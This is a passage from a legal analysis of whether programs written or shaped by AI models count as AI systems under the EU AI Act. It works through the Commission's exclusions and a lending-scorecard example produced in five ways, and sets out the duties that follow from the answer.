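The second reading could cover too much software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and a company that sells a coding model is not typical. But if AI authorship were enough to establish inference, most of Anthropic's new software could count as AI, including any billing scripts and access checks that Claude wrote. The other six elements would exclude very little of it, since nearly all software runs on a machine, works by itself and affects something.

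Lawmakers have already dropped a definition that broad. The first draft of the Act, in 2021, had an annex of techniques that counted as AI, including general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, critics objected mainly that it would have covered many conventional programs, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the annex in a compromise draft. Treating ordinary billing scripts as AI systems would recreate that problem on a larger scale.

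One reply is that being classified as an AI system has little effect in most cases. The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* mention an estimate of 85% from the time of the original proposal. That answers the objection for a billing script, but not for a program whose purpose is on the high-risk list, where the classification matters a great deal.

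The better reply is that, under the second reading, the test is whether a model derived the rule the program uses to reach its outputs, not whether a model wrote the code. If an accountant specifies how to calculate an invoice and a model writes the code, the model has only transcribed the accountant's rules, and the program remains ordinary software. A firm can therefore use AI to write all its code without all of it counting as AI systems.

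This distinction is harder to apply to long programs, because no specification covers everything. Suppose a company tells a model exactly how to calculate wages. The model still has to choose how to round fractions of a cent, how often to retry a failed bank transfer, and what to do about an employee with no tax number. The number of retries doesn't affect what anyone earns, but if the model chose to withhold all pay until the tax number arrives, it has made a rule that determines whether someone gets paid, possibly in a part of the code that no one at the company read.

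The sensible approach is to look for choices like this one, which can change an important outcome, and ask who made them. It is unclear how many such choices it takes before the whole program counts as inferred. Poretschkin and Naeven point out the same gap for data, since the Act does not specify how strongly data must shape a mapping.

Treating AI authorship as sufficient would also produce results unrelated to risk. Suppose a benefits office uses a calculator that applies limits set out in law, and asks an AI model to rewrite the code in a newer language. The limits, applicants and awards stay the same. If authorship were enough, the new version could be a high-risk AI system, while a neighbouring office still running the old code would be using ordinary software.

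## Testing the program against the exclusions for ordinary software

The rewritten benefits calculator also falls outside the Act for a more direct reason. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies and other legal entities. Human beings set the benefit limits, so this exclusion applies even though a model generated the new code. The insurer's program is harder to classify, because a model proposed the figure of 500 and somebody at the insurer accepted it.

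### What it takes to define a rule

"Defined" could mean three things here. A person might have to specify what the rule is, leaving the model only the job of writing it in code. It might be enough to review a rule that a model proposed and then adopt it. Or it might be enough to press accept. The recital's exclusion covers very different programs depending on the meaning:

| | A person must specify the rule | Reviewing and adopting it is enough | Pressing accept is enough |
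|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed rules | Exclusion applies | Exclusion applies | Exclusion applies |
| Model-chosen rules | Does not apply | Applies if someone reviewed them | Exclusion applies |
| Search-derived rules | Does not apply | Applies if someone reviewed them | Exclusion applies |

The reasoning in the last column would exclude too much. According to Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe coding*, some coding tools can now produce whole applications from a prompt, and the user need not review the code or even understand how it works. If pressing accept counted as defining the rules, all these applications would fall outside the Act, and so would every neural network, because somebody approves its release too.

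A stronger argument is that people can make a rule their own by reviewing and adopting it. Civil servants draft statutes, but we still regard parliament as the lawmaker because it enacts them. A manager who reads the insurer's four lines, understands them and takes responsibility for them arguably makes them the insurer's rule in the same way.

The recital's wording counts against this. "Solely" suggests that lawmakers cared about who contributed to the rule, and a model that came up with the 500 contributed to it whatever the manager did next. The phrase "natural persons" also counts against it, because the authority to adopt the insurer's rules belongs to the insurer, which is a company. A test based on authority would be unlikely to mention only human beings. The lawmakers were more likely contrasting people with machines as the source of a rule.

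An expert needs only a minute to read and approve a small decision tree fitted to past claims. If that approval were enough to take a program outside the Act, readable machine-learning models would fall outside it as soon as someone approved them. Merging two bands did not undo the inference in Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard, so merely approving the bands would not either.

But a review can go far enough to become specification. Say the manager puts the model's draft aside and looks at costs. Checking a claim costs €40, and checks save the insurer 8% of the amount claimed on average. Checking a claim of amount *a* is then worthwhile only if

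$$0.08\,a > 40, \quad\text{that is, } a > 500$$

She arrives at the model's figure, but now a person has defined the limit, and she would have chosen 400 if a check had cost €32. Her use of past claims doesn't change that. Poretschkin and Naeven put the setting of a scorecard's bands at Level 0 even when people set them after studying tables of past defaults, because human reasoning determined the structure. She would also need her own reason for the other condition, that the customer has no earlier claims. Because she saw the 500 before she did the sum, an authority might want to see her notes.

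Copyright law raises a related problem. Baker McKenzie's *Vibe coding legal pitfalls when AI agents write software* says that when an AI agent makes the design choices, the link between human decisions and the code may become too weak to identify the author with certainty. The comparison is limited, because software copyright protects the way the code is written, while the recital is about the rules in it. People defined every rule in the Python program that decides who gets a GLP-1 drug, although a model wrote all the code.

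### Human rules that can still count as AI

Transcribed rules meet the recital's exclusion on every reading, but programs that use them might still count as AI. The European Commission's examples of AI include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, whose rules came from doctors. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, on its blog Data Protection Report, traces the contradiction to Recital 12, which excludes rules defined by people but includes techniques that depend on such rules. The Commission later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the ones it counts as AI.

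One way to reconcile the two is to read "automatically execute operations" literally. The drug coverage rule checks a few facts and approves or refuses, exactly as written. A diagnostic system might combine dozens of rules, using the conclusion of one as a premise of the next, and diagnose a set of symptoms that no doctor had considered. It would then be reasoning from human rules, not just executing them. Norton Rose Fulbright suspects a cruder distinction, in which basic rules are outside the definition and complex ones inside it, whoever wrote them. The drug coverage rule is outside the definition on either reading, but this is less clear for a rule engine that works through a whole statute, like the one Aethis sells.

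### Basic data processing

The Commission adds four groups of excluded systems in section 5.2 of its definition guidelines. Basic data processing is the group closest to the recital. Under paragraph 46, basic data processing systems follow predefined, explicit instructions. They run on "fixed human-programmed rules" and involve no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". The examples include ordinary spreadsheets and a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month.

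In use, the insurer's four lines work much like that database search, since they compare stored facts with fixed values. But the lifecycle includes the building phase, so how the lines were produced also matters.

A person's rules are still "human-programmed" in the sense that matters for the recital when a language model only translates them into Python, because the term cannot refer to who typed the code. Programmers have long used compilers to translate their code into processor instructions. No person writes those instructions, but nobody doubts that people programmed the result. A language model translates less reliably than a compiler, and it does more than translate when it resolves an ambiguity in the specification.

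At the end of the passage, the Commission refers to AI techniques used "to generate outputs". This suggests that the learning or reasoning should have some bearing on how the program reaches its answers, and when a model only transcribes rules into code, it has none. A strict authority might reply that a model reasons whenever it writes code, even when it transcribes rules. That reading overlooks the Commission's wording and would deny the exclusion to any billing script that a model helped to write.

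For model-chosen rules, the insurer could argue that all the learning took place in the lifecycle of a different product, when another company trained the language model. That argument addresses learning but not reasoning, because the model worked out a limit at the insurer's request. Whether language models reason as people do is disputed, but the Commission says that simple logic engines can "reason", so it evidently uses the word in an undemanding sense. Paragraph 46 therefore probably doesn't cover model-chosen rules. It clearly doesn't cover rules that the insurer found by scoring candidates on past claims, because that is learning from data.

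Under paragraph 47, software intended only for describing data, testing hypotheses or drawing charts is also outside the definition. The Commission's example is a dashboard that shows sales by region but does not recommend how to improve them. The exclusion depends on what the software is for, so the insurer's dashboard of monthly claims would still be excluded if a model wrote it and even chose the charts.

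### Classical heuristics

Paragraph 48 is more promising for the insurer. The Commission describes classical heuristics as experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions efficiently, and excludes them because they apply predefined rules instead of learning from data. The Commission does not specify who must write the rules.

Its example is a chess program that uses minimax. The program considers each of its possible moves, assumes that the opponent will find the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the least bad outcome. It cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stops after a few moves and scores the position with a heuristic, perhaps

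$$E = 9q + 5r + 3b + 3n + p$$

where the letters stand for its lead over the opponent in queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The weights are traditional values that players settled on through experience.

A language model could write the same program and supply the same weights from general knowledge. The program would still apply predefined rules and would not have learned from recorded games, so paragraph 48 gives no obvious reason to treat it differently. The insurer can make the same argument about its 500, because the rule is approximate, fixed in advance and not based on past claims.

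The result changes if a computer plays thousands of games with different weights and keeps the best. The program looks the same afterwards, but the Commission describes its own example as working "without requiring prior learning from data", and *prior* learning must mean learning before the game starts. Paragraph 48 does not mention who wrote the program, but it does limit how the program can have acquired its rules, so it does not support excluding a program whose rules were found by search.

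Using trial and error does not by itself make DeepMind's game policies classical heuristics. The Commission lists "trial-and-error strategies" as typical of such heuristics, but reinforcement learning, which it counts as AI, works by trial and error too. The difference is probably that a learning system keeps what worked for next time, while a heuristic program can try several options to solve a problem and then discard them. DeepMind's search kept what worked by writing it into the code.

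Two doubts remain about whether rules chosen by a language model count as heuristics. First, the Commission presumably meant human experience when it wrote "experience-based", and a language model gets its version of that experience through machine learning. Second, heuristics are for cases where finding the exact answer would take too much work, as in chess or in checking every small claim. The asylum criteria fit that description poorly, because there is no exact calculation for them to approximate.

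The insurer's four lines may therefore qualify for exclusion under paragraph 48 even though they fail paragraph 46, because the groups are alternatives. Recital 12 lends some support, since it separately distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches", a phrase that does not require a human author. Still, the case for excluding a model-chosen heuristic is only arguable, and relying on it alone would be risky for a program with a high-risk purpose.

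### Optimisation and simple prediction

Fewer generated programs will fall into the other two groups. Paragraphs 42 to 45 cover systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation, which find the best value of some quantity within given limits. In the Commission's examples, machine learning speeds up a physics-based weather forecast or helps to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission excludes such systems on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and that any automatic adjustments improve computing performance and not how the system makes decisions.

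The insurer's program doesn't qualify because it decides claims and doesn't speed up an established calculation. A parcel company might have a better case if a generated rule only supplied a starting route and its planning software then calculated the final one. The Commission accepts "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" as aids of this kind, so the rule could qualify even if a search had found it using last year's deliveries. Some code that AI has written for data centres may qualify on similar grounds.

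The Commission also names linear and logistic regression as established methods, and readers disagree about what this excludes. The answer matters for mixed systems such as Mahesh and colleagues' predictor of successful founders, in which a logistic regression weighs rules written by a model. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) treats regression as an explicit example of a system that is not AI. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026), Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant only systems that speed up the calculation of regressions. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) also rejects a general exclusion. It argues that using regression to decide who gets public benefits involves adjusting a decision-making model, something paragraph 45 distinguishes from improving performance.

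The narrower reading fits the weather and satellite examples better, since machine learning only assists another calculation in both. Even the broad reading would exempt only the founder predictor's fitted weights, not its rules, which came from a search.

Paragraphs 49 to 51 exclude systems whose "performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission gives the examples of predicting a share price from its historical average and tomorrow's temperature from last week's. An AI-generated program that forecast next week's claims by averaging the last ten weeks would fall under this exclusion.

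Read literally, though, the exclusion covers any system whose performance a simple rule *could* match, whatever the system does. A neural network that predicted no better than an average would then fall outside the Act because it performed poorly. Villalobos-Quesada also notes that the Commission sets no threshold for performance. It seems safer to limit the exclusion to systems like those in the examples, which mostly estimate averages or provide a baseline for judging better models. The insurer's program decides whether to pay, so it is not one of them.

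### What follows when no exclusion applies

A program that fits none of these exclusions is not automatically an AI system. The recital excludes systems whose rules were defined by people alone, but it does not bring every other system into the definition. Suppose the insurer's manager cannot choose between limits of 400 and 600, so she lets a random number generator pick a figure in between, and it picks 500. No person defined that limit, but nothing inferred it either.

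Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) describes inference as an ability to create output "without being bound solely by human-defined rules". This is a fair shorthand for how AI differs from traditional software, but it can't be the whole test, because the random limit would then count as inference. An authority still has to show that a program meets Article 3(1), and for the insurer's model-chosen rule this depends on whether inference in the building phase is enough.

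Villalobos-Quesada found the same gap in a real system. SPIDeRR uses logistic regression to estimate a person's probability of having certain rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables, and the computer fitted a coefficient for each one. The coefficients are now fixed, and a person could do the remaining calculation by hand. She found that the system inferred during development but very little, if at all, in use. It did not seem to match any of the Commission's excluded examples, yet she could not say conclusively that it was an AI system, because neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how much inference or autonomy a system needs to qualify.

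### Objections to the Commission's list

People with quite different interests criticised the exclusions. The ICCL, which wants the Act to protect people affected by automated decisions, responded the day after the guidelines appeared in February 2025. It mainly objected that paragraph 42 contradicts Recital 12. Under the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the Commission describes models that have this capacity and do not go beyond such processing. Poretschkin and Naeven make the same point, and add that training almost any machine learning model is an optimisation problem because it means minimising a measure of error.

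Law firms that advise businesses also criticised the exclusions. Norton Rose Fulbright notes in *Data Protection Report* that the Commission excludes classical heuristics for being rule-based, although it counts several rule-based approaches as AI in paragraph 39. Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, finds it odd to exclude optimisation when many AI tools do nothing else. It also objects that the weather example seems to depend on the system's purpose rather than its technology.

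Linklaters and the ICCL both reject the idea that long use can show a system to be only basic data processing. The ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre", and it looks even stranger when applied to generated programs, because the Commission does not say whether the age of the program or of the technique counts. The insurer's four lines are new, but they use if-then rules, which are as old as programming.

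In the guidelines themselves, the Commission answers that no exhaustive list is possible, that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and that each system needs its own assessment. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about missing examples, but not to the charge of contradiction, because even an incomplete list should be consistent. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) reports that Tatjana Evas, a Commission official, promised to keep refining the guidelines. But when the Commission formally adopted the text that July, it kept the passages that the ICCL had quoted, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists no replacement among the later guidelines.

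At the same event, the European Law Institute presented an alternative with three factors: how much data or specialist knowledge went into development, how far the system creates know-how while operating, and how indeterminate its outputs are. The insurer's program scores zero on the last two. Its score on the first could be close to zero or very high, depending on whether the text used to train the language model counts, so the institute's factors would not settle the hardest question about rules chosen by a language model.

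The guidelines are not binding, so courts and national authorities can depart from them. Villalobos-Quesada reports that some countries, including the Netherlands, have published their own guidance, and she warns that differing interpretations could give the same system different obligations in different countries. For example, a company that sold benefits software across the EU and relied on paragraph 48 might satisfy the authority in one member state but not in another, and only the Court of Justice could decide which authority was right.

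## A worked example: one lending program produced in five ways

A lender's scorecard is short enough to show in full, so the program can stay the same in each case while only how it was produced changes. Poretschkin and Naeven print a small scorecard on the first page of their paper and ask whether it is a result of AI as the Act defines it. It uses two facts, the applicant's monthly income and the number of times they have paid 30 to 59 days late. The points for each are in brackets below, and the other figures are total scores.

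| Monthly income | Never late (8) | Late once (−13) | Late twice or more (−29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3,000 (−4) | 4 | −17 | −33 |
| Over 3,000, up to 5,000 (−3) | 5 | −16 | −32 |
| Over 5,000, up to 7,000 (0) | 8 | −13 | −29 |
| Over 7,000, up to 10,000 (3) | 11 | −10 | −26 |
| 10,000 or more (5) | 13 | −8 | −24 |
| Not recorded (2) | 10 | −11 | −27 |

Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores zero or more, a cut-off invented for this example. An applicant who earns 4,000 and has never paid late scores −3 + 8 = 5 and gets the loan. An applicant who earns 12,000 and has paid late once scores 5 − 13 = −8 and is refused.

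At this cut-off, income does not affect the result. Every applicant who has never paid late passes, and everyone else fails. Any whole-number cut-off from −7 to 4 has the same effect. With a cut-off of 6, the lender would also refuse the applicant who earns 4,000, so whoever picks the cut-off decides whether income counts.

If the program is an AI system, it is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a score based on payment behaviour and income that supports decisions on consumer credit or mortgages. The Commission would leave out special loans, such as those for leisure or travel, so the lender in this example offers ordinary consumer credit.

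### Five origins and five answers

In all five cases below, the two applicants get the same decisions as before. The quoted words come from Recital 12, except in case E, where they come from Article 3(1).

| How the lender got its decisions | Likely answer | Deciding words | Strength | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A credit officer writes the table and cut-off, and a model codes them | Not an AI system | "rules defined solely by natural persons" | Strong | The points came from a statistical fit, or the model chose the cut-off |
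| B. The officer states a goal, and a model picks the factors, points and cut-off | Probably an AI system | "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data" | Weak | The officer works out the rule afresh, or a court treats it as a classical heuristic |
| C. A model searches over programs scored on past loans | AI system | "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives" | Fairly strong | The officer fixed the factors and bands, and the search only set the points |
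| D. A model writes code to imitate a trained classifier | AI system | "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data" | Fairly strong | The classifier was a plain regression or applied human rules |
| E. A model decides each application | AI system | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Very strong | The model stops handling applications |

The officer's own table is the easiest case to classify, even though the model has to resolve one small ambiguity when it writes the code. The printed card puts an income of exactly 10,000 in two bands, one worth 3 points and the other worth 5. At a cut-off of zero, the model can choose either band without changing anyone's result. The case would be different if the officer had left the cut-off blank and the model had filled it in, because the model would then have decided whether income mattered.

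An authority might still doubt that she wrote the table. Leaving income blank earns 2 points, while stating an income of 6,000 earns none, and a lender would be unlikely to reward an omission on purpose. The difference reflects Poretschkin and Naeven's training data, in which 5.48% of borrowers with no recorded income defaulted, compared with 8.80% of those in the lowest income group. An officer could have studied such figures and set the points herself, and the rule would still be hers, but it would not be entirely hers if she copied the points from a regression.

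Case B is the most open to dispute because the officer gave the model no past loans. As with the insurer's 500, the lender can argue that the card is a classical heuristic, and an authority can answer that the model derived it from the officer's request. The model may also have drawn on other people's loan data. The dataset behind the printed card has been public since 2011, so a language model's training data could have included scorecards fitted to it. The lender could not tell whether the −13 came from one of those cards or was a guess.

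In case C, past loans shape the rule directly. The exclusion for systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match is a weak defence for a program that decides whether people can borrow, even though the lender's card makes the same decisions as a rule that looks only at late payments.

Imitating a classifier, as in case D, takes little work when there are only 18 combinations. A developer could run the trained classifier on a typical applicant from each one, then have a language model write code that produces the same outputs. The lender might say that the classifier was a separate system that never went into use, but its outputs, which were based on past loans, determined the rule. Poretschkin and Naeven insist on examining the whole development process because looking only at the last step can give the wrong result.

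In case E, it makes no difference whose rule the language model follows, because the model still produces each decision. Even if the lender put the officer's table in the prompt and told the model to apply it, the model could misread the table or add up the points wrongly. Moving the same table into ordinary code would turn case E into case A.

### When the officer and the search produce the same code

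Suppose the officer in case A and the search in case C arrive at the same table and cut-off, and the resulting files match character for character. The lender in case A has ordinary software, while the lender in case C has a high-risk AI system. If each lender refuses an applicant with the same income and payment history, only the applicant in case C has the Act's protection. An authority could not tell the programs apart by testing them, so it would need the record of how each was produced.

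The two programs differ in one respect, which makes this less arbitrary than it looks. If the past loans had been different, the search could have returned a different table, while the officer's table would have changed only if she had chosen to change it. Errors in the loan records, or old prejudices in the decisions behind them, could therefore have passed into the searched table without anyone noticing. An officer can have prejudices too, but someone can ask her why she took off 13 points for a late payment, whereas the only explanation for a number in the searched table is that the table scored well.

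The same comparison helps when a lender uses both methods. If the officer wrote her table first and a later search found nothing better, the program is still hers because the search changed nothing. If she replaced her draft with the search result, the past loans determined what the lender now uses.

A test based on origin is harder to apply once rules circulate. Suppose an officer at a second lender copies the searched table into her own manual. She did not define the rule by copying it, so on a strict reading her lender's program is not based on rules defined solely by people. But many lending rules that look like human judgment may go back to a forgotten regression run decades ago. Neither the Act nor the guidelines limit how far back an authority should look. It would be reasonable to stop at what the people building the program knew or could easily have found out.

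### How the Fraunhofer scorecards were made

Poretschkin and Naeven built two full scorecards, one structured by an algorithm and one by people, to predict whether a borrower will fall more than 90 days behind on payments. They first removed age and number of dependants from the data for ethical reasons, then used 70% of the records to build the scorecards and kept 30% for testing.

They also set the same limits for both. Each band had to contain at least 5% of borrowers, and risk had to move in one direction from band to band, so that a higher income could not count against an applicant. (They allowed a few exceptions, including one for missing incomes.) The differences lie in who or what did the work within those limits:

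| Step | Semi-automated card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing each factor into bands | Decision tree (Level 3a) | People (Level 0) |
| Choosing the factors | Automatic procedure (Level 2) | People, using a statistical measure |
| Setting the points | Logistic regression (Level 1) | Logistic regression (Level 1) |
| Whole card | Level 3a | Level 1 |

The automatic procedure added one factor at a time and stopped when the next one improved a measure of accuracy by less than 0.002. Each method led to six factors, and five were the same in both.

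Before the regression, both methods replaced each band *B* with a number called its weight of evidence:

$$\text{WoE}(B) = \ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Here *p*₀ is the share of good borrowers who fall in the band, and *p*₁ is the share of defaulters who do. For people who had never paid 30 to 59 days late, the value is 0.532 on both cards, so a good borrower is about 1.7 times as likely as a defaulter to be in that band. The regression then set a weight for each factor, and the researchers scaled the results so that 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. On the semi-automated card, a first late payment lowers the score by 21 points, which slightly more than halves those odds.

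The income bands differ much more. The decision tree produced eight ranges, with boundaries such as 3,332.5 and 3,920.5, while the researchers settled on five, with boundaries at round thousands. But the researchers adjusted their boundaries step by step to maximise a measure of how well the bands separate good borrowers from defaulters, which is close to what the tree does automatically. Manual banding still stays at Level 0 because people made the final choice.

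As Poretschkin and Naeven argue, an expert can remove the inference by replacing the tree's bands. But replacing the bands for only one factor, such as income, would leave the tree's bands for the others in place, and the card would stay at Level 3a. Even if the expert replaced every band, the card would still be at Level 2 because the factors were chosen automatically. A lender that wanted a manual card would also have to choose the factors by hand.

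### The dispute over logistic regression

Even the manual card contains numbers fitted to data, because logistic regression set its points. The method estimates the probability of default from an applicant's facts *x*:

$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

People choose the form of this equation, and a fitting procedure calculates the weights *w* and the constant *b* from past loans. The equation then stays fixed, and anyone can check the sum. As with a generated program, the question is whether a fixed, readable rule counts as AI if something other than a person worked out part of it beforehand.

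Officials have disagreed on this question for years. A compromise draft of the Act listed logistic regression as a machine learning technique, but the final text does not mention it. Banks wanted it kept out of the definition of an AI system, according to MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over regression in credit scoring delayed the guidelines on the definition. When the guidelines came out, *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described systems based on logistic regression as excluded. The next day, the ICCL argued that the guidelines kept those systems within the definition.

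The European Commission says in paragraph 41 of its guidelines that some systems that infer only narrowly "may" fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This helps lenders only a little, because although a finished scorecard can't adjust itself, neither can a neural network once its training has ended. Nine months after the guidelines first appeared, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article by banking supervisors, still reported "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

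The most detailed argument for excluding regression is in the German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026). The actuaries say that regression lacks three elements of the definition: adaptiveness, autonomy and inference. Adaptiveness is optional, so lacking it does not exclude regression. On autonomy, they say that experts fully specify the equation, including its parameters. But in their own example, which predicts motor insurance claims, the parameter column is headed "Estimate", and they describe each update as a new statistical estimation. Experts choose to include a driver's age in the equation, but its effect on the prediction is calculated from the claims data.

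Their case on inference is better. They argue that the equation limits the possible results in advance, and that anyone can reproduce and explain each result. In the motor insurance example, which uses made-up figures, moving up one regional class multiplies the expected number of claims by

$$e^{0.18} \approx 1.20$$

whatever the driver's age or mileage. No single number in a neural network can be read in this way. Still, a small decision tree is just as easy to reproduce and explain, and few people doubt that a tree can be AI. The actuaries' list of methods to exclude also contains clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups and which the Commission names as a technique of unsupervised learning. They accept that a grey area remains.

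In March, the European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked lawmakers to exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring, whether or not they count as AI. It argued that a small, stable set of parameters explains how such models work, and that banking supervisors already check them. The exclusion would not extend to a regression that forms part of a more complex AI system, so it might not cover the semi-automated card, because a decision tree built its bands. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the central bank's opinion among the documents that lawmakers took into account, but lawmakers left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

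These two arguments lead to different results for generated programs. If regression is excluded mainly because people can understand the finished model, the same reasoning covers the small scorecard in cases A to D, however the lender obtained it. The actuaries also want professionals to have specified the model in advance. The officer's own table meets that condition, and a searched table might if she had fixed the factors and bands beforehand. A table that an AI generated from a one-line request would not, even if it were identical. Lenders that adopted the actuaries' test would therefore have to show who chose the factors and the form of the score, and when.

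## Working out which duties depend on the answer

The answer matters a great deal to the lender and hardly at all to the insurer. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk purposes, includes checking whether individuals are creditworthy. If the lender's scorecard is an AI system, the lender would therefore have a long list of duties to meet before using it. The annex's only entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, whereas the insurer's four lines only decide whether to pay a small claim at once. Even if the insurer lost the argument about the figure of 500 and accepted that its program is an AI system, it would have almost no duties as a result.

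### Duties on every AI system

Most AI systems are in the insurer's position. Article 4 still requires everyone who provides an AI system or uses one professionally to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, so the European Commission slightly overstates the case when it describes these systems as free of any requirements. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in 2026, partly because of the burden on small firms, and companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of knowledge. The insurer would have this duty whether or not its program counts as an AI system, because its staff used an AI model to write the program.

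Article 5 bans some practices, so classification can decide whether a program is legal. Suppose a call centre has a model write a program that marks an employee as angry when her voice exceeds certain limits for volume and speed. The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If the model chose the limits, the program is probably an AI system and therefore banned. If a manager specified them, the ban doesn't apply, although data protection law still might.

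A lender has to watch for the ban on social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to their behaviour. A search over past records could produce a rule that uses complaints from neighbours to predict default, and the rule would remain unless somebody noticed the problem.

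Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits this duty to genuine two-way exchanges. The duty doesn't cover a claims form that collects data and sends an automatic reply, whether a person or an AI wrote the rules behind it.

### Which uses are high-risk

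An employer's program can easily have a listed purpose. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) summarise the Commission's draft guidelines in *AI Act Update*. Under the draft, a tool that scores CVs is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, and so is one that gives shifts to the most punctual workers. Allocating office space or lunch breaks is not significant enough to make a tool high-risk. An employer that has a model write a program for assigning desks therefore has no reason to spend money finding out whether the program is an AI system.

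Firms cannot get the same result through their contracts. Simon and colleagues note that a term forbidding high-risk use is not enough by itself if the marketing or technical documents point to such a use.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that is covered by one of the product safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment. A language model could write software that controls how fast a lift's doors close, or software that only chooses the order of the floors. In the Commission's examples, the first is a safety component because a fault could injure someone, but the second is not.

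Article 6(3) exempts some systems with an Annex III purpose if they pose no significant risk of harm. The system must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
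- It prepares for an assessment that is relevant to a listed purpose.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The lender's scorecard profiles applicants by evaluating their income and payment record, so it does not qualify. An employer could use the exemption for a program that files applications by job number, but not for one that ranks the applicants. Most programs that make important decisions about people evaluate them in some way, so the exemption will rarely cover AI-written programs of that kind.

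A provider that qualifies still has to enter its system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the entry in 2026 but kept the requirement, which they considered crucial for public accountability. A firm that decides its program is not an AI system at all doesn't have to register it. This gives firms a reason to argue first that their programs fall outside the definition, and the public can't easily find out when they do.

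### What the lender would have to do

In case B, an officer stated a goal and a model picked the scorecard's factors, points and cut-off. If an authority decides that the scorecard is an AI system, the lender is both its provider and its deployer, because it developed the scorecard and put it into service for its own use. The lender then has the provider's duties, which are the heavier share. If it had bought the same scorecard from a software company, that company would normally have those duties instead.

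| Article | What it requires | What it could mean for the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures set in advance | Decide before testing how many good borrowers the card may refuse |
| 10, data | Use data of suitable quality | Check that the test cases resemble the lender's applicants |
| 11, documentation | Prepare a technical file before use | Describe how the lender arrived at the points and the cut-off |
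| 12, logs | Record events automatically | Add code, because the card itself records nothing |
| 13, instructions | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Warn staff that income has no effect at a cut-off of zero |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Let a trained officer approve someone the card refuses |
| 15, accuracy and security | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and resist errors and attacks | Prevent anyone from quietly changing −13 to 0 |
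| 43, conformity assessment | Check the system against these requirements before use | The lender does this itself, with no outside body |
| 49, registration | Enter the system in the EU database | Register before the first real applicant |

If the officer wrote the table and cut-off herself, as in case A, the Act imposes none of the duties listed here, even though the running program is identical.

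Financial institutions such as banks can meet most of the duty to have a quality management system by following existing rules on their internal governance. The same applies to the duty to monitor the AI system in use. Ordinary employers don't get this relief, though small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for the technical file.

As deployers, the lender and the employer must assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or assists decisions about them. The employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Under Article 27, the lender must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to the authority. The assessment describes who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them,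 and how they can complain. A private employer does not need to do this assessment unless it provides public services.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system with an Annex III purpose other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The applicant who earned 12,000, had paid late once and got no loan could ask what role the scorecard played and what the main elements of the decision were. The lender would have to tell her that her one late payment took off 13 points and that no income could have made up for it. If the officer had written the card, she would have no such right under the Act, though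 she might still have one under data protection law.

### Data duties when nobody trained a model

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to record where their data came from and to look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Paragraph 6 limits these duties to testing data for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models".

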